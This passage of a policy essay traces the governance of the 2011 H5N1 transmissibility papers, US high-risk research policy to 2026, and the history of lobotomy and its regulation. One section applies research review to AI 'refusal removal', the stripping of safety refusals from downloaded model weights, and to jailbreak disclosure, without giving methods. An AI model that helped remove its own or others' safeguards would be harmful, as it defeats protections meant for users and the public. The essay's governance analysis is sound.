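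Redaction could also hide only part of the work. Fouchier had announced the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw either paper, and both teams had used well-known techniques. Other specialists therefore knew that the experiment was possible and roughly how to begin.

The board's view of the danger had changed too. Fouchier clarified that his altered virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and Kawaoka's virus had not killed any ferrets. Members also saw unpublished data on wild viruses and heard a classified security briefing. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the review was flawed, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH),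 which had funded the research, denied slanting the agenda.

It is hard to say how much the new evidence mattered, because members who still preferred redaction could no longer vote for it with any hope that it would work. The vote is therefore poor evidence that redaction was a bad idea in principle. The majority urged the government to build a sharing system for future cases, and wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would help someone make a virus both deadly and easily spread. But Nature's editors decided not to consider redacted papers or restricted access again.

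### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had more power to stop publication than the American government did. Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), but the only legal means they could find was export control. Once Fouchier submitted the final version to Science, an American journal, the US constitution would protect the journal's right to publish it, so the Dutch government insisted that he get an export licence before submitting.

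Fouchier argued that the work was basic research and so exempt, and at first planned to submit it without a licence. The possible penalty for doing so was six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, shortly after hosting an international meeting on the research.

Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been entitled to require a licence. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from suing. No court has settled whether the work counted as basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for a paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, said scientists generally assumed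 that the requirement still applied. To test the requirement, a scientist would have to sue before applying for a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

Van der Bruggen also pointed out that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people abroad could read the paper within minutes. A law that applies only when something is sent across a border is a poor fit for material published online.

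### The arguments over withholding the methods

People who wanted the methods withheld relied mainly on the scale of the possible harm. The 1918 pandemic virus was devastating, even though it killed a smaller share of its victims than H5N1 does. Even a small chance that published methods would help someone release a contagious H5N1 might therefore outweigh a good deal of scientific benefit. The dissenters on the board also argued that the risk would begin on publication, while the public would wait years for much of the benefit, because health services could not yet monitor wild viruses well enough to detect a dangerous new strain before it spread.

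Supporters of publication replied that scientists publish methods so that others can check and extend the work. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quoted a scientist saying that unknown researchers often do the best experiments. This is a strong objection even to a well-run sharing system, because officials would naturally approve the established laboratories they knew. Supporters also argued that the findings could help countries assess new strains and choose vaccines. A terrorist would need considerable laboratory skill as well as the paper.

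Gottron and Shea point out that no accepted method exists for calculating these probabilities, so reasonable people could disagree. The dissenters' argument about timing is persuasive, but it is a better argument for delaying publication until health services can use the findings than for permanent secrecy. Redaction also did little to prevent accidents, since either virus could have escaped from the laboratory that made it even if nothing had been published. The only sure way to avoid that risk was not to make the virus.

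### Review before funding

NIH was partly responsible for the problem. In 2006 it convened a panel on research priorities, which called for experiments on how bird flu might evolve, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH then paid both teams to do such work. In 2007 NSABB proposed a system for spotting risky projects early, but the government had not put one in place by 2011.

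The first such policy came out in March 2012, during the board's second review. It required funding agencies to review work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins if the work could have any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. H5N1 was on the list, so the policy would have covered both projects. Under a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, the government would fund an experiment only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly, so officials had to decide before funding an experiment whether its results would be safe to share.

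In 2014, after accidents at government laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the government stopped funding some experiments on flu and two other viruses. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and compared safer methods. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely, and that nobody can accurately weigh the risks and benefits of research with unpredictable results. The same is true of most basic research, but unpredictability is a weak defence of experiments that could start a pandemic by accident.

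| US measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of March 2012 | Funding agencies review work on listed agents | Replaced |
| Framework of 2017 | The health department reviews proposals that could create a pandemic pathogen | Replaced |
| Policy of May 2024 | Combines the earlier rules and covers more pathogens | Replaced |
| Executive order of May 2025 | Suspends federally funded work that might be dangerous and orders a new policy | In force |
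| Policy of July 2026 | Bans federal money for seven kinds of research and sends uncertain cases to an independent board | In force; agencies and institutions are phasing it in |

The 2017 framework ended the funding pause at the health department, but the department reviewed only four proposals under it in seven years, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It approved two with changes, funded the safer part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create pathogens covered by the framework. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant work may have escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

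Epstein also criticises the 2024 policy for dropping what he considers the most important rule in the 2017 framework, that a pathogen made in the laboratory must be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that rule, researchers could make a pathogen that would never have threatened anyone and justify it by what they might learn. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that called for a replacement.

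The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It denies federal funding to research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent board must review any project that might fit this description before an agency can fund it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Audits are a sensible response to the low number of reviews under the 2017 framework. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

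Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and the new review system are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Even people who wanted stricter rules have doubts about these. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The wording gives them some reason for concern. The ban's reach depends partly on weighing a project's medical benefits against its possible harm, so a scientist may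 not know before applying whether a project is banned.

### Applying early review to software

Organisations that fund or employ AI researchers could copy the basic idea. Before a project on refusal removal starts, a funder could ask which details the team means to publish, who needs them and when the team will warn developers. Researchers can answer more freely at that stage than when a finished paper is waiting at a journal. Anyone who wants details withheld should first arrange a way to share them with the people who need them. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks could do this.

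Reviewers would need criteria as well. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) suggests considering restrictions when research could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and someone could misuse the findings with little extra information or skill. An easy new way to remove refusals would usually meet the last three conditions, since people could immediately apply it to models they had already downloaded. Whether it could cause substantial harm depends on the model. A funder should also ask what attackers can already do without the new method.

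The main weakness of this approach is its limited reach. The 2026 policy covers some privately funded biology, because an institution that takes any federal life-science money must also monitor risky work that others fund. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. A programmer who works alone on refusal removal, as many free-software developers do, may have no funder or institution.

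Biologists also need a laboratory to turn a design into an organism. The 2026 policy mostly leaves purely computational research alone, even when it produces designs for new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the approach to AI as monitoring rather than an outright ban. The policy does apply once a scientist seeks federal money to make an agent, so reviewers have a second chance to intervene between the design and the experiment. Refusal removal has no such stage, because anyone who has the program and a model's weights can make a stripped copy without asking for money or laboratory space.

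## Psychosurgery from 1935 to 1954: how it spread and why the response was slow

In the 1930s no official body had to approve a new operation before surgeons tried it on patients or published the results. In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz set out to treat mental illness by destroying connections in the brain's frontal lobes. He needed only a willing surgeon and an asylum that would send patients. In 1948 delegates from 26 countries came to Lisbon for the first international congress on psychosurgery, and the following year Moniz shared a Nobel Prize. Yet by the summer of 1936 psychiatrists had already raised many of the objections that later discredited the operation.

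### Moniz's first twenty patients

Moniz was already well known for a method of X-raying the brain's blood vessels, but he had never worked in an asylum and had published almost nothing on psychiatry. Kotowicz (2005), in *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz*, compares how Moniz prepared for the X-ray method and for psychosurgery. Moniz experimented on animals, corpses and patients for three years before he obtained the first X-ray image of the vessels in a living patient's brain. Before the first psychiatric operation, he spent two years in what he called "solitary meditation". He reasoned that obsessive thoughts came from nerve cell connections that had become fixed, and that cutting them would free the patient. No test of the time could show whether a patient had such connections.

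The neurosurgeon Pedro Almeida Lima operated on 20 patients under Moniz's direction, finishing in February 1936. In March, Moniz reported that seven patients had improved greatly and seven somewhat, that six had not changed, and that nobody had died. Fourteen of the 20 left his clinic within 11 days, and follow-up on each patient ended between one and ten weeks after surgery. Moniz declared the first patient cured, though she never left the asylum. Nine of the 20 suffered from depression, which often lifts without treatment, and at least one patient had been ill for only four weeks. Moniz changed his method partway through but reported all 20 cases as a single group.

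A second series had less impressive results. Torkildsen's *Lessons to be learnt from the history of lobotomy* describes 18 patients with schizophrenia, of whom Moniz considered three almost cured and two much better. Moniz and Lima still concluded that the operation was simple and safe. According to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, Moniz called it "always safe" in a 1937 paper and mentioned no adverse events, although his first report had listed confusion and incontinence.

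The absence of deaths among Moniz's patients made a strong impression. When the Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt operated on six asylum patients in 1888 and 1889, one died and another drowned soon after leaving hospital. His colleagues' hostility ended his work. Moniz also had a great reputation, and within about a year doctors in Italy, Romania, Brazil and the United States had copied him. One Italian reviewer thought the theory doubtful and the surgery destructive, but found the practical results "quite satisfying".

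### Freeman and Watts

Walter Freeman, a neurologist at George Washington University, read an early report by Moniz in the spring of 1936 and wrote to him in May. That September, he and the neurosurgeon James Watts operated on their first patient, Alice Hammatt, who had depression. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) reports that six days later she was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language, but the operation still counted as a success. Freeman and Watts operated on 20 people within two months. They soon modified the technique and called it lobotomy, while British doctors kept Moniz's term, leucotomy.

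By 1942 the two had operated on more than 200 patients. They reported that 63% had improved, 24% had not changed and 14% were worse. In 1941 they operated on Rosemary Kennedy, a 23-year-old sister of the future president. Torkildsen writes that afterwards she could no longer walk or talk and needed care for the rest of her life.

Freeman and Watts published these results in a book, *Psychosurgery*, which Kotowicz considers far superior to Moniz's hasty report. The book gave other doctors a standard method and a much larger set of cases, but it had the same weakness: the doctors who performed the operation also judged the results. At this stage Freeman and Watts advised using the operation only for severe illness that had not responded to other treatment, as *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* notes, but they had no way to make other doctors follow that advice.

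### An operation without a surgeon

The standard operation required a neurosurgeon and an operating room, which most state mental hospitals did not have, though Freeman thought their patients needed lobotomy most. In 1946 he introduced the transorbital method, adapted from an Italian technique, which reached the brain through the eye socket. It took about ten minutes and required no drilling into the skull, and an electric shock could replace the anaesthetic. According to Torkildsen, Freeman held that it required no surgical training and, strictly speaking, not even a qualified doctor.

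Watts objected to the method, to Freeman's poor sterile technique and to operating outside a hospital theatre, and their partnership ended in 1947. Other surgeons were scornful but did not stop Freeman. In Lit Hub's *A Brief and Awful History of the Lobotomy*, the sociologist Andrew Scull describes a demonstration in Hartford, Connecticut, in November 1948, before more than two dozen neurosurgeons, neurologists and psychiatrists. Freeman had no surgical training and no licence to practise in Connecticut, but apparently nobody present minded. He could operate on 20 or more patients in a day.

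The historian Edward Shorter counts 684 lobotomies in the United States from 1940 to 1944 and 5,074 in 1949. Estimates of the American total vary widely. Discover's *Is Lobotomy Back?* gives perhaps 35,000 over about 20 years, and Proto (2015) cites an estimate of 60,000 between 1936 and 1956. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026), a review of the psychologist Elliot Valenstein's history *Great and Desperate Cures*, gives a total of about 50,000, of which about 10,000 were transorbital. Freeman performed 3,439 lobotomies of all kinds, the last of them in 1967.

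If those proportions are roughly right, about four-fifths of American patients had an operation that needed a surgeon. The transorbital method made lobotomy available at hospitals that could not otherwise have offered it, but it does not account for most of the growth.

British figures support the same conclusion. Surgeons in Britain did not perform their first leucotomy until December 1940. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, cites a survey published in 1961 that put the number of patients who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954 at more than 10,000. England and Wales had less than a third of the American population, so the two rates were broadly similar. Yet few British doctors used the transorbital method. Britain dealt with the shortage of surgeons differently. The London neurosurgeon Wylie McKissock, for example, spent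 his Saturdays travelling to mental hospitals across southern England and Wales, and performed thousands of operations.

### Crowded hospitals and no effective drug

Valenstein lists six reasons doctors adopted lobotomy so readily, and the state of the mental hospitals is the easiest to document. In 1948 the American Psychiatric Association estimated that these hospitals were more than 50% overcrowded. Twenty-nine had no psychiatrist. Mental patients filled 55% of the country's hospital beds, but only 1,200 of its 300,000 registered nurses worked in psychiatric nursing. The war had added thousands of traumatised veterans to the patient population.

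Doctors had little to offer these patients until 1954, when chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for psychosis, reached American hospitals. Before then, the main treatments for severe illness were insulin comas and seizures induced with drugs or electricity. Valenstein wrote that people thought almost any treatment worth trying "as long as it did not require much money" or many skilled staff. Psychosurgery met both conditions because it was a single operation that might let a patient go home.

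Some hospitals openly chose patients for the trouble they caused. At Netherne Hospital in Surrey, the superintendent wrote in 1943 that he had selected the most disturbed patients regardless of their prospects, because they upset the others and took up the staff's time. Of his first 50 patients, two died and two left hospital, one of whom relapsed. Two-thirds of those who stayed showed some improvement and needed less supervision.

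Crowding cannot explain every operation, however. At Belmont Hospital, also in Surrey, the psychiatrist William Sargant arranged leucotomies mainly for people who had never been in a mental hospital, for complaints that included anorexia and dermatitis. Freeman used the transorbital method on people whose illness he considered too mild for the standard operation. Once doctors believed the treatment was safe, they were willing to use it on patients who were not adding to the crowding.

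### What doctors counted as success

A violent patient who became quiet after surgery looked better to a ward doctor and was often easier to live with. The British Board of Control, which supervised mental hospitals, surveyed the first 1,000 cases up to the end of 1944. It found that 36% had left hospital, 6% had died and 58% were still there, many of them described as quieter or easier to nurse. Counting these quieter patients as improved gave the operation a majority of successes, even though most patients had not left hospital.

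Torkildsen points out that psychiatry had few objective measures, and lobotomy did well on them. Patients' intelligence test scores often did not fall, and staff needed to physically restrain them less. Neither measure captured the changes that troubled critics, such as the loss of initiative and feeling. Freeman himself called the result "surgically induced childhood" and expected patients to grow out of it.

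Families often agreed with the doctors. Raz (2014), in *Interpreting lobotomy*, studied Freeman's correspondence with patients and relatives and found that both he and they valued work and the end of visible suffering above almost everything else. Freeman charted whether each patient held a job or did housework. A daughter reported with approval that her mother had become "a pretty reliable dishwasher". One father described a son who lived in an institution, had developed seizures from the operation and had been badly burned during one of them. The father was still thankful, because his son no longer suffered as he had before.

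This gratitude helps explain why so few people complained. A sister thanked Freeman and Watts for their concern even after a patient died following a second operation. The letters probably give too favourable a picture, because contented families had more reason to stay in touch for decades and patients who could no longer write could not contribute. But they are good evidence that doctors did not always impose the operation on unwilling people. One woman in her twenties, who had already had two lobotomies, wrote to ask Freeman when he would perform the third, and she killed herself in 1956.

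### Short follow-up and no comparison group

Hardly any of the early studies examined how patients would have fared without the operation, so they could not show whether it worked. Swayze (1995), in *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics*, reviewed the literature from 1935 to 1954 and found a large number of uncontrolled studies reporting considerable benefit in at least a third of patients. If a quarter of similar patients would have recovered anyway, an improvement rate of a third would mean that the operation helped only about eight in every hundred, and the deaths and injuries it caused would have to be weighed against that gain.

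British doctors tried to restrict the operation to people who would not recover on their own. Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, sets out the usual criteria, which included a failure of other treatments and "negligible chances of spontaneous improvement". Those chances were a matter of opinion, which doctors could have tested only by withholding surgery from some eligible patients and comparing the two groups. The later survey of England and Wales found that more than 40% of patients had recovered or greatly improved, but it could not show how many would have done so without the operation.

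Doctors could publish good results within weeks, while the harm often took years to appear. Diogo Furtado, a young assistant of Moniz, presented the second series of patients to a medical society in Paris in July 1936. Twelve years later he followed them up and found relapses, epileptic seizures and many early deaths. Moniz said he learned of this only when Furtado reported it at the Lisbon congress. By then other doctors had relied on Moniz's short reports for more than a decade.

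Some results never reached the journals. The doctors who performed Britain's first leucotomies, in Bristol, described eight of their nine patients in The Lancet in July 1941. The ninth, a 27-year-old woman, had died after the surgeon cut a blood vessel. Even the eight published cases included a death from a heart attack two days after surgery and four people who never left hospital, but doctors at mental hospitals throughout the country took up the operation after reading about them. Doctors who looked honestly at poor results sometimes stopped operating. St Lawrence's Hospital in Caterham tried leucotomy on 44 people with learning disabilities in 1944. Five died, twelve got worse and most of the rest hardly changed. The hospital gave up the operation, but it had no power over programmes elsewhere.

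The death rate is still uncertain. Kotowicz puts it at up to 4% when surgeons operated on a large scale. Torkildsen gives 14% for Freeman's patients. That figure is far above most other estimates and matches the share of patients that Freeman and Watts reported as worse.

### Deference to doctors and weak consent

The medical ethics of the period left treatment decisions largely to the individual doctor. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* calls those ethics paternalistic and notes that doctors sought to relieve suffering even when treatment had serious side effects. Doctors also deferred to one another. The French psychiatrist Gaston Ferdière agreed with critics that Moniz's theory was a kind of mythology but operated anyway, partly because he trusted Moniz's scientific integrity. Freeman said he would never have taken up psychosurgery if he had not met Moniz in person.

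A hospital director could block psychosurgery only at their own hospital. When the director of the asylum that had supplied Moniz's first patients refused to send more, Moniz found patients elsewhere. William Alanson White, who ran the large federal mental hospital where Freeman directed the laboratories, would not let Freeman operate on patients there, so Freeman operated at the university hospital instead. White's successor later gave cautious permission. In Britain, London County Council turned down Sargant's request to introduce leucotomy at Belmont, then allowed it after the Bristol results came out. In each case, only a refusal from everyone would have stopped the work.

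Patients had even less say. The first nine patients in Bristol were all legally detained. The surgeon Geoffrey Knight explained that the team at Runwell Hospital in Essex had begun with people of "low potential" so it could observe the harmful effects before operating on people with more to lose. Rampton, an institution for people then called mental defectives, operated on a young woman who turned out to have been held illegally for 18 years.

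American law also gave doctors great power over people in state hospitals. *Psychosis Without Meaning*, by the historian Joel Braslow, describes a woman whom a judge committed to Stockton State Hospital in California in 1952. Her doctor would not release her, although she and her husband both wanted her to leave. A patient in that position could hardly consent freely to surgery or insist on refusing it. Surgeons were supposed to get permission from the patient or a relative, but the law set few rules about what they had to explain first. No American court used the phrase "informed consent" until 1957.

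### Favourable press and the Nobel Prize

Newspapers and magazines helped create demand for lobotomy. Its supporters presented it as a "miracle cure" that would empty the asylums, according to the publisher of Jenell Johnson's history *American Lobotomy* (2014). Freeman courted journalists skillfully. Gretchen Diefenbach and colleagues examined popular articles published from 1935 to 1960 and found that the early ones were uncritical and sensational, even though dissenting doctors were available to interview. Coverage grew more negative over time.

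It is harder to show how many operations the articles caused, because the families who wrote to Freeman were often desperate before they read any of them. Britain had a comparable rate of surgery without a promoter like Freeman, which suggests that publicity sped up the spread in the United States but was not essential to it. Reporters also depended on what doctors told them, and Torkildsen notes that Freeman and Watts greatly understated the adverse effects in their own publications.

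The Nobel committee had better information than the newspapers. After Freeman nominated Moniz in 1943, it asked the Swedish psychiatrist Erik Essen-Möller to evaluate the operation. Essen-Möller reported a death rate of about 3.5%, noted that nobody had properly compared the operation with other treatments, and called it mutilating. He advised against the prize. After nine more nominations arrived in 1949, the committee asked a neurosurgeon, Herbert Olivecrona, for an evaluation. He considered the personality changes of minor importance.

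Olivecrona also gave the *Award ceremony speech*. He acknowledged personality changes and said that doctors had to apply very strict criteria for some patients, but he called leucotomy one of the most important discoveries ever made in psychiatric treatment. One benefit he listed was that, in less favourable cases, staff could keep the patient in a "quiet" ward.

The Nobel Prize Museum's *Controversial Nobel Prizes in history* acknowledges that the 1949 prize gave the technique status. But the prize came too late to explain the spread, because American and British use both peaked that year. It probably protected the operation afterwards, since hospitals still performing it in the early 1950s could cite the award.

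### The early critics

Mind Hacks' *The early years of the frontal lobotomy* (2011) points out that criticism of lobotomy, including of Moniz's careless research, is as old as the operation. The best-informed critic was José de Matos Sobral Cid, professor of psychiatry in Lisbon and the asylum director who stopped sending Moniz patients. The first 20 patients had come from Sobral Cid's asylum and gone back to it, so he had seen far more of them after surgery than Moniz had. He travelled to Paris for Furtado's presentation in July 1936 and told the meeting that the patients were "diminished" and their personalities degraded. He thought the apparent benefits were merely effects of shock, like those soldiers show after a head injury. Another psychiatrist at the meeting, Paul Courbon, warned of epilepsy and brain abscesses in later years.

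Moniz attributed Cid's objections to jealousy and told Freeman that psychiatrists were hopeless at treating mental illness. Kotowicz argues that this professional rivalry decided the outcome. Psychiatrists in Paris received the operation coldly, but neurologists and neurosurgeons did not need their approval, and many were eager to try a technically easy procedure in a new field. Cid might have followed his former patients and published what became of them, but he died suddenly in 1941.

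Other critics had less contact with the patients. Soviet reviewers objected in the late 1930s that fear and depression often went away without surgery, and their government banned the operation in 1950. In 1943 the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott wrote to The Lancet against any treatment that permanently damaged the brain, even one that sometimes helped. Doctors who had watched a tormented patient become calm could easily dismiss this moral objection. Critics who asked for evidence had almost no published cases of their own, while supporters had hundreds. Nobody required the supporters to collect the evidence these critics wanted before operating on more patients.

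### Whether the doctors acted reasonably

Historians still disagree about how harshly to judge this episode. Jack Pressman's *Last Resort* (1998) makes the fullest case for understanding the doctors on their own terms. Pressman argues that lobotomy appeared to work by the measures that hospitals, families and psychiatrists then used, and that modern standards of proof did not yet exist. Randomised trials were indeed very new, and Britain's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis was published only in 1948. Swayze likewise considers the use of psychosurgery "understandable" at a time when nothing else worked for psychosis. Raz extends the argument to patients and families, who she says helped decide what counted as a good result. Braslow sees treatment and discipline as so closely mixed in state hospitals that doctors could sincerely regard controlling a patient as part of the cure.

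Scull rejects this view. He thinks it has become fashionable to treat lobotomy as a defensible response to crowded hospitals. He calls Freeman and William Scoville, a Connecticut neurosurgeon who operated alongside Freeman in Hartford, moral monsters who damaged people in pursuit of fame. Valenstein also stresses ambition, particularly Moniz's, whose colleagues had repeatedly nominated him for a Nobel Prize for his earlier work. But he regards the operation as a product of mainstream medicine. In his account, most of the people involved were respected doctors working with few safeguards, and somebody else would probably have done the same if Moniz had never lived.

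Pressman and Raz explain persuasively why a doctor in 1937 might try the operation on a patient who had spent years in torment, but their account is less persuasive for the following decade, because much of the criticism came from people who shared the standards of the time. The Swiss surgeon François Ody, who had himself removed part of a patient's brain, rebuked Moniz for claiming cures without waiting to see whether they lasted. In the 1940s, Essen-Möller asked for comparisons with other treatments. McKissock, who performed more leucotomies than almost anyone, condemned the transorbital method as a breach of ordinary surgical hygiene. Watts, who had helped invent the American operation, still believed in it when he broke with Freeman over the simplified version.

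## Psychosurgery after 1950: investigation, restriction and decline

Lobotomy was already in decline when American courts and legislatures first dealt with psychosurgery. Its use in the United States and Britain peaked in 1949. The Soviet Union banned it in 1950, and the drug chlorpromazine reached American hospitals in 1954. One of the most damaging studies of lobotomy appeared only in 1964, and the first American court case came in 1973. By then surgeons had mostly replaced lobotomy with smaller, more precise operations, and the American debate of the 1970s was about those operations.

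### Controlled studies

A few research teams eventually compared psychosurgery patients with patients who had no operation. A Columbia University team made an early comparison in 1947 at Greystone Park, a state mental hospital in New Jersey. Its surgeons removed selected parts of the frontal cortex from 24 patients, and psychologists tested them and 24 patients who had no operation. They found little lasting loss of mental ability after surgery. This was much better evidence than Moniz's, but the groups were small. The surgeons had also used a more limited operation than the standard lobotomy, so the reassuring results did not necessarily apply to patients elsewhere.

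*A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients*, published in the American Journal of Psychiatry in 1951, dealt mainly with schizophrenia. The researchers took their controls from patients whom doctors had also selected for lobotomy, which was a sensible way to get two similar groups. They concluded that 50% to 60% of well-chosen patients would improve significantly, with few relapses in the first two years. About 37% of the patients who had surgery left hospital.

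Many people with schizophrenia also left hospital without surgery. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications*, a study of old hospital records, cites earlier research which found that 54.9% of people first admitted with schizophrenia between 1913 and 1922 left hospital within ten years, before lobotomy or modern drugs existed. Lobotomy patients had often been ill for much longer than newly admitted patients, so fewer of them would have recovered without surgery, but some probably would have.

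The Canadian neurosurgeon Kenneth McKenzie reported on lobotomy both with and without a comparison group. In 1946 he and a colleague described 27 patients who had the operation in Ontario between 1941 and 1944. According to the Ontario broadcaster TVO, they regarded only four as total failures, and the only significant complication they noticed was a temporary increase in sex drive in a quarter of the patients. One man they did not count as a failure had relapsed twice, wandered from home and could not keep a job for more than a few months.

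In 1964 McKenzie and another colleague, G. Kaczanowski, published a five-year controlled study of lobotomy. As Todkill (1999) recounts in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, they unexpectedly found no significant difference in discharge rates between patients who had the operation and those who had not. They concluded that patients recovered no more often with the operation than without it. Supporters had promised that lobotomy would get people out of the asylums, and by that measure it had failed. Some patients may still have suffered less while they remained in hospital, which discharge rates would not show.

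The US Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former servicemen, published its own controlled study in 1959, too late to help most of the patients. PBS's *The 'forgotten' lobotomies on World War II vets* (2013) cites a Wall Street Journal count of 1,930 documented lobotomies on veterans during and after the war, and gaps in the records suggest there were more.

Controlled research therefore did little to start the decline. The early studies tended to reassure doctors, and the later ones came out after most hospitals had given up the operation. Enthusiasts also kept publishing results without an unoperated comparison group. Walter Freeman's *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956* followed up 3,000 patients and reported that some 70% of those with schizophrenia were living outside hospital after five to ten years. The rate was twice as high for private patients as for those from state hospitals,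 which suggests that patients' circumstances, or how ill they were before surgery, mattered at least as much as the operation.

### The Soviet ban and the arrival of chlorpromazine

Soviet doctors used lobotomy to treat schizophrenia in the 1940s, until the Ministry of Health prohibited it in 1950. The reasons were partly scientific and partly political, since Soviet medicine was under pressure to conform to the theories of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. The ministry controlled the hospitals, so it could stop the operation without persuading each surgeon or waiting for a court. The ban is the clearest case of a government ending lobotomy, but it didn't apply in the countries where most of the operations took place. It came four years before American hospitals had a drug to offer instead.

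In those countries, chlorpromazine met the need that had made lobotomy attractive. It calmed disturbed patients, cost little and required no surgeon. Doctors could also stop the drug if it did not suit a patient, while the brain damage from a lobotomy was permanent.

Use of lobotomy peaked five years before the drug arrived, so the drug cannot explain why the decline began, although many people credit it with ending the practice. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), which contains the report of a national commission on research ethics, attributes the sharp decline of the 1950s to the new drugs and to reports of undesirable side effects.

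In the mid-1950s about three-quarters of British psychosurgical operations were standard leucotomies. By the end of the decade surgeons still performed about 500 operations a year, but only about a fifth were standard. If drugs had been the only reason for the decline, doctors would have had no particular reason to abandon the standard operation faster than the others. They were evidently also trying to avoid the damage it did.

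Drugs probably account for most of the fall in the number of operations after 1954, because they gave hospitals an alternative for very many patients. Growing awareness of harm better explains the first years of the decline and the move to smaller operations. Nobody has measured the two effects separately. They reinforced each other, since doctors found it easier to admit the harm once they had something else to prescribe.

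### Surgery for violence and the campaign against it

During the 1960s surgeons became better at destroying very small areas deep in the brain, using a frame fixed to the head to guide their instruments. They hoped to relieve crippling symptoms without the damage of a lobotomy, and a few also hoped to treat violence. In September 1967, after riots in several American cities, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin wrote to the Journal of the American Medical Association. They suggested that doctors might prevent some riots and other "senseless violence" by finding people with brain disease and, where appropriate, operating on them.

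Mark and Ervin returned to the idea in their 1970 book *Violence and the Brain*. Most of their own patients had seizures as well as uncontrolled aggression, and the doctors stimulated or destroyed part of the amygdala, a small brain structure involved in fear and anger. They performed about 20 such operations and reported that many of the patients improved. These patients were not rioters, and the proposal about riots went far beyond this evidence.

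Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist in Washington, led the opposition. He wrote of a "return of the lobotomy" and had two long articles entered in the Congressional Record in 1972. He argued that surgeons were operating more often without scientific justification, and that the authorities could use surgery to control black people, women and political dissidents. This fear became more plausible after news that three California prisoners had undergone psychosurgery and reports that the Justice Department was funding research that might involve more prisoners. Ebony magazine brought the dispute to a large black readership in February 1973.

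Frank Ervin and the bioethicist Willard Gaylin both answered that surgery would be a very poor way to control a population. Each operation takes a skilled team and an operating theatre, whereas a government could reach millions through drugs, schools or television. Their argument is a good reply to the fear of mass control but a weak one to the fear for prisoners and mental patients, because an institution could send them for surgery one at a time.

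Breggin's claim that psychosurgery was increasing has little support. In a survey of American neurosurgeons for the American Psychiatric Association, 75 reported performing it in 1971 and 59 in 1973. The campaign was still effective. The Justice Department's agency stopped supporting research that involved psychosurgery in February 1974. In September 1973, Senator J. Glenn Beall had proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in federally funded hospitals, but senators removed it from the bill because they thought they knew too little to justify it, and Congress ordered a study instead.

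### Kaimowitz and consent in an institution

The first American court case on psychosurgery concerned a man identified only as John Doe. The authorities had charged Doe with the murder and rape of a student nurse but never tried him, and a court committed him to a Michigan state hospital in 1955 as a "criminal sexual psychopath". In November 1972, after more than 17 years there, he moved to a clinic in Detroit for an experiment that the state legislature had funded. The researchers wanted to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that reduces the effect of male hormones. They planned to use 24 patients, but Doe was the only suitable candidate for surgery they could find. He and his parents had signed a consent form. A scientific committee and a patients' rights committee had approved the project.

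The surgeons were due to implant electrodes in Doe's brain around mid-January 1973. Early that month Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, heard of the plan, told the Detroit Free Press, and then sued. After the publicity, the state's mental health director stopped the funding, and the researchers gave up the project. In March the judges ruled Doe's detention unconstitutional, and they later ordered his release.

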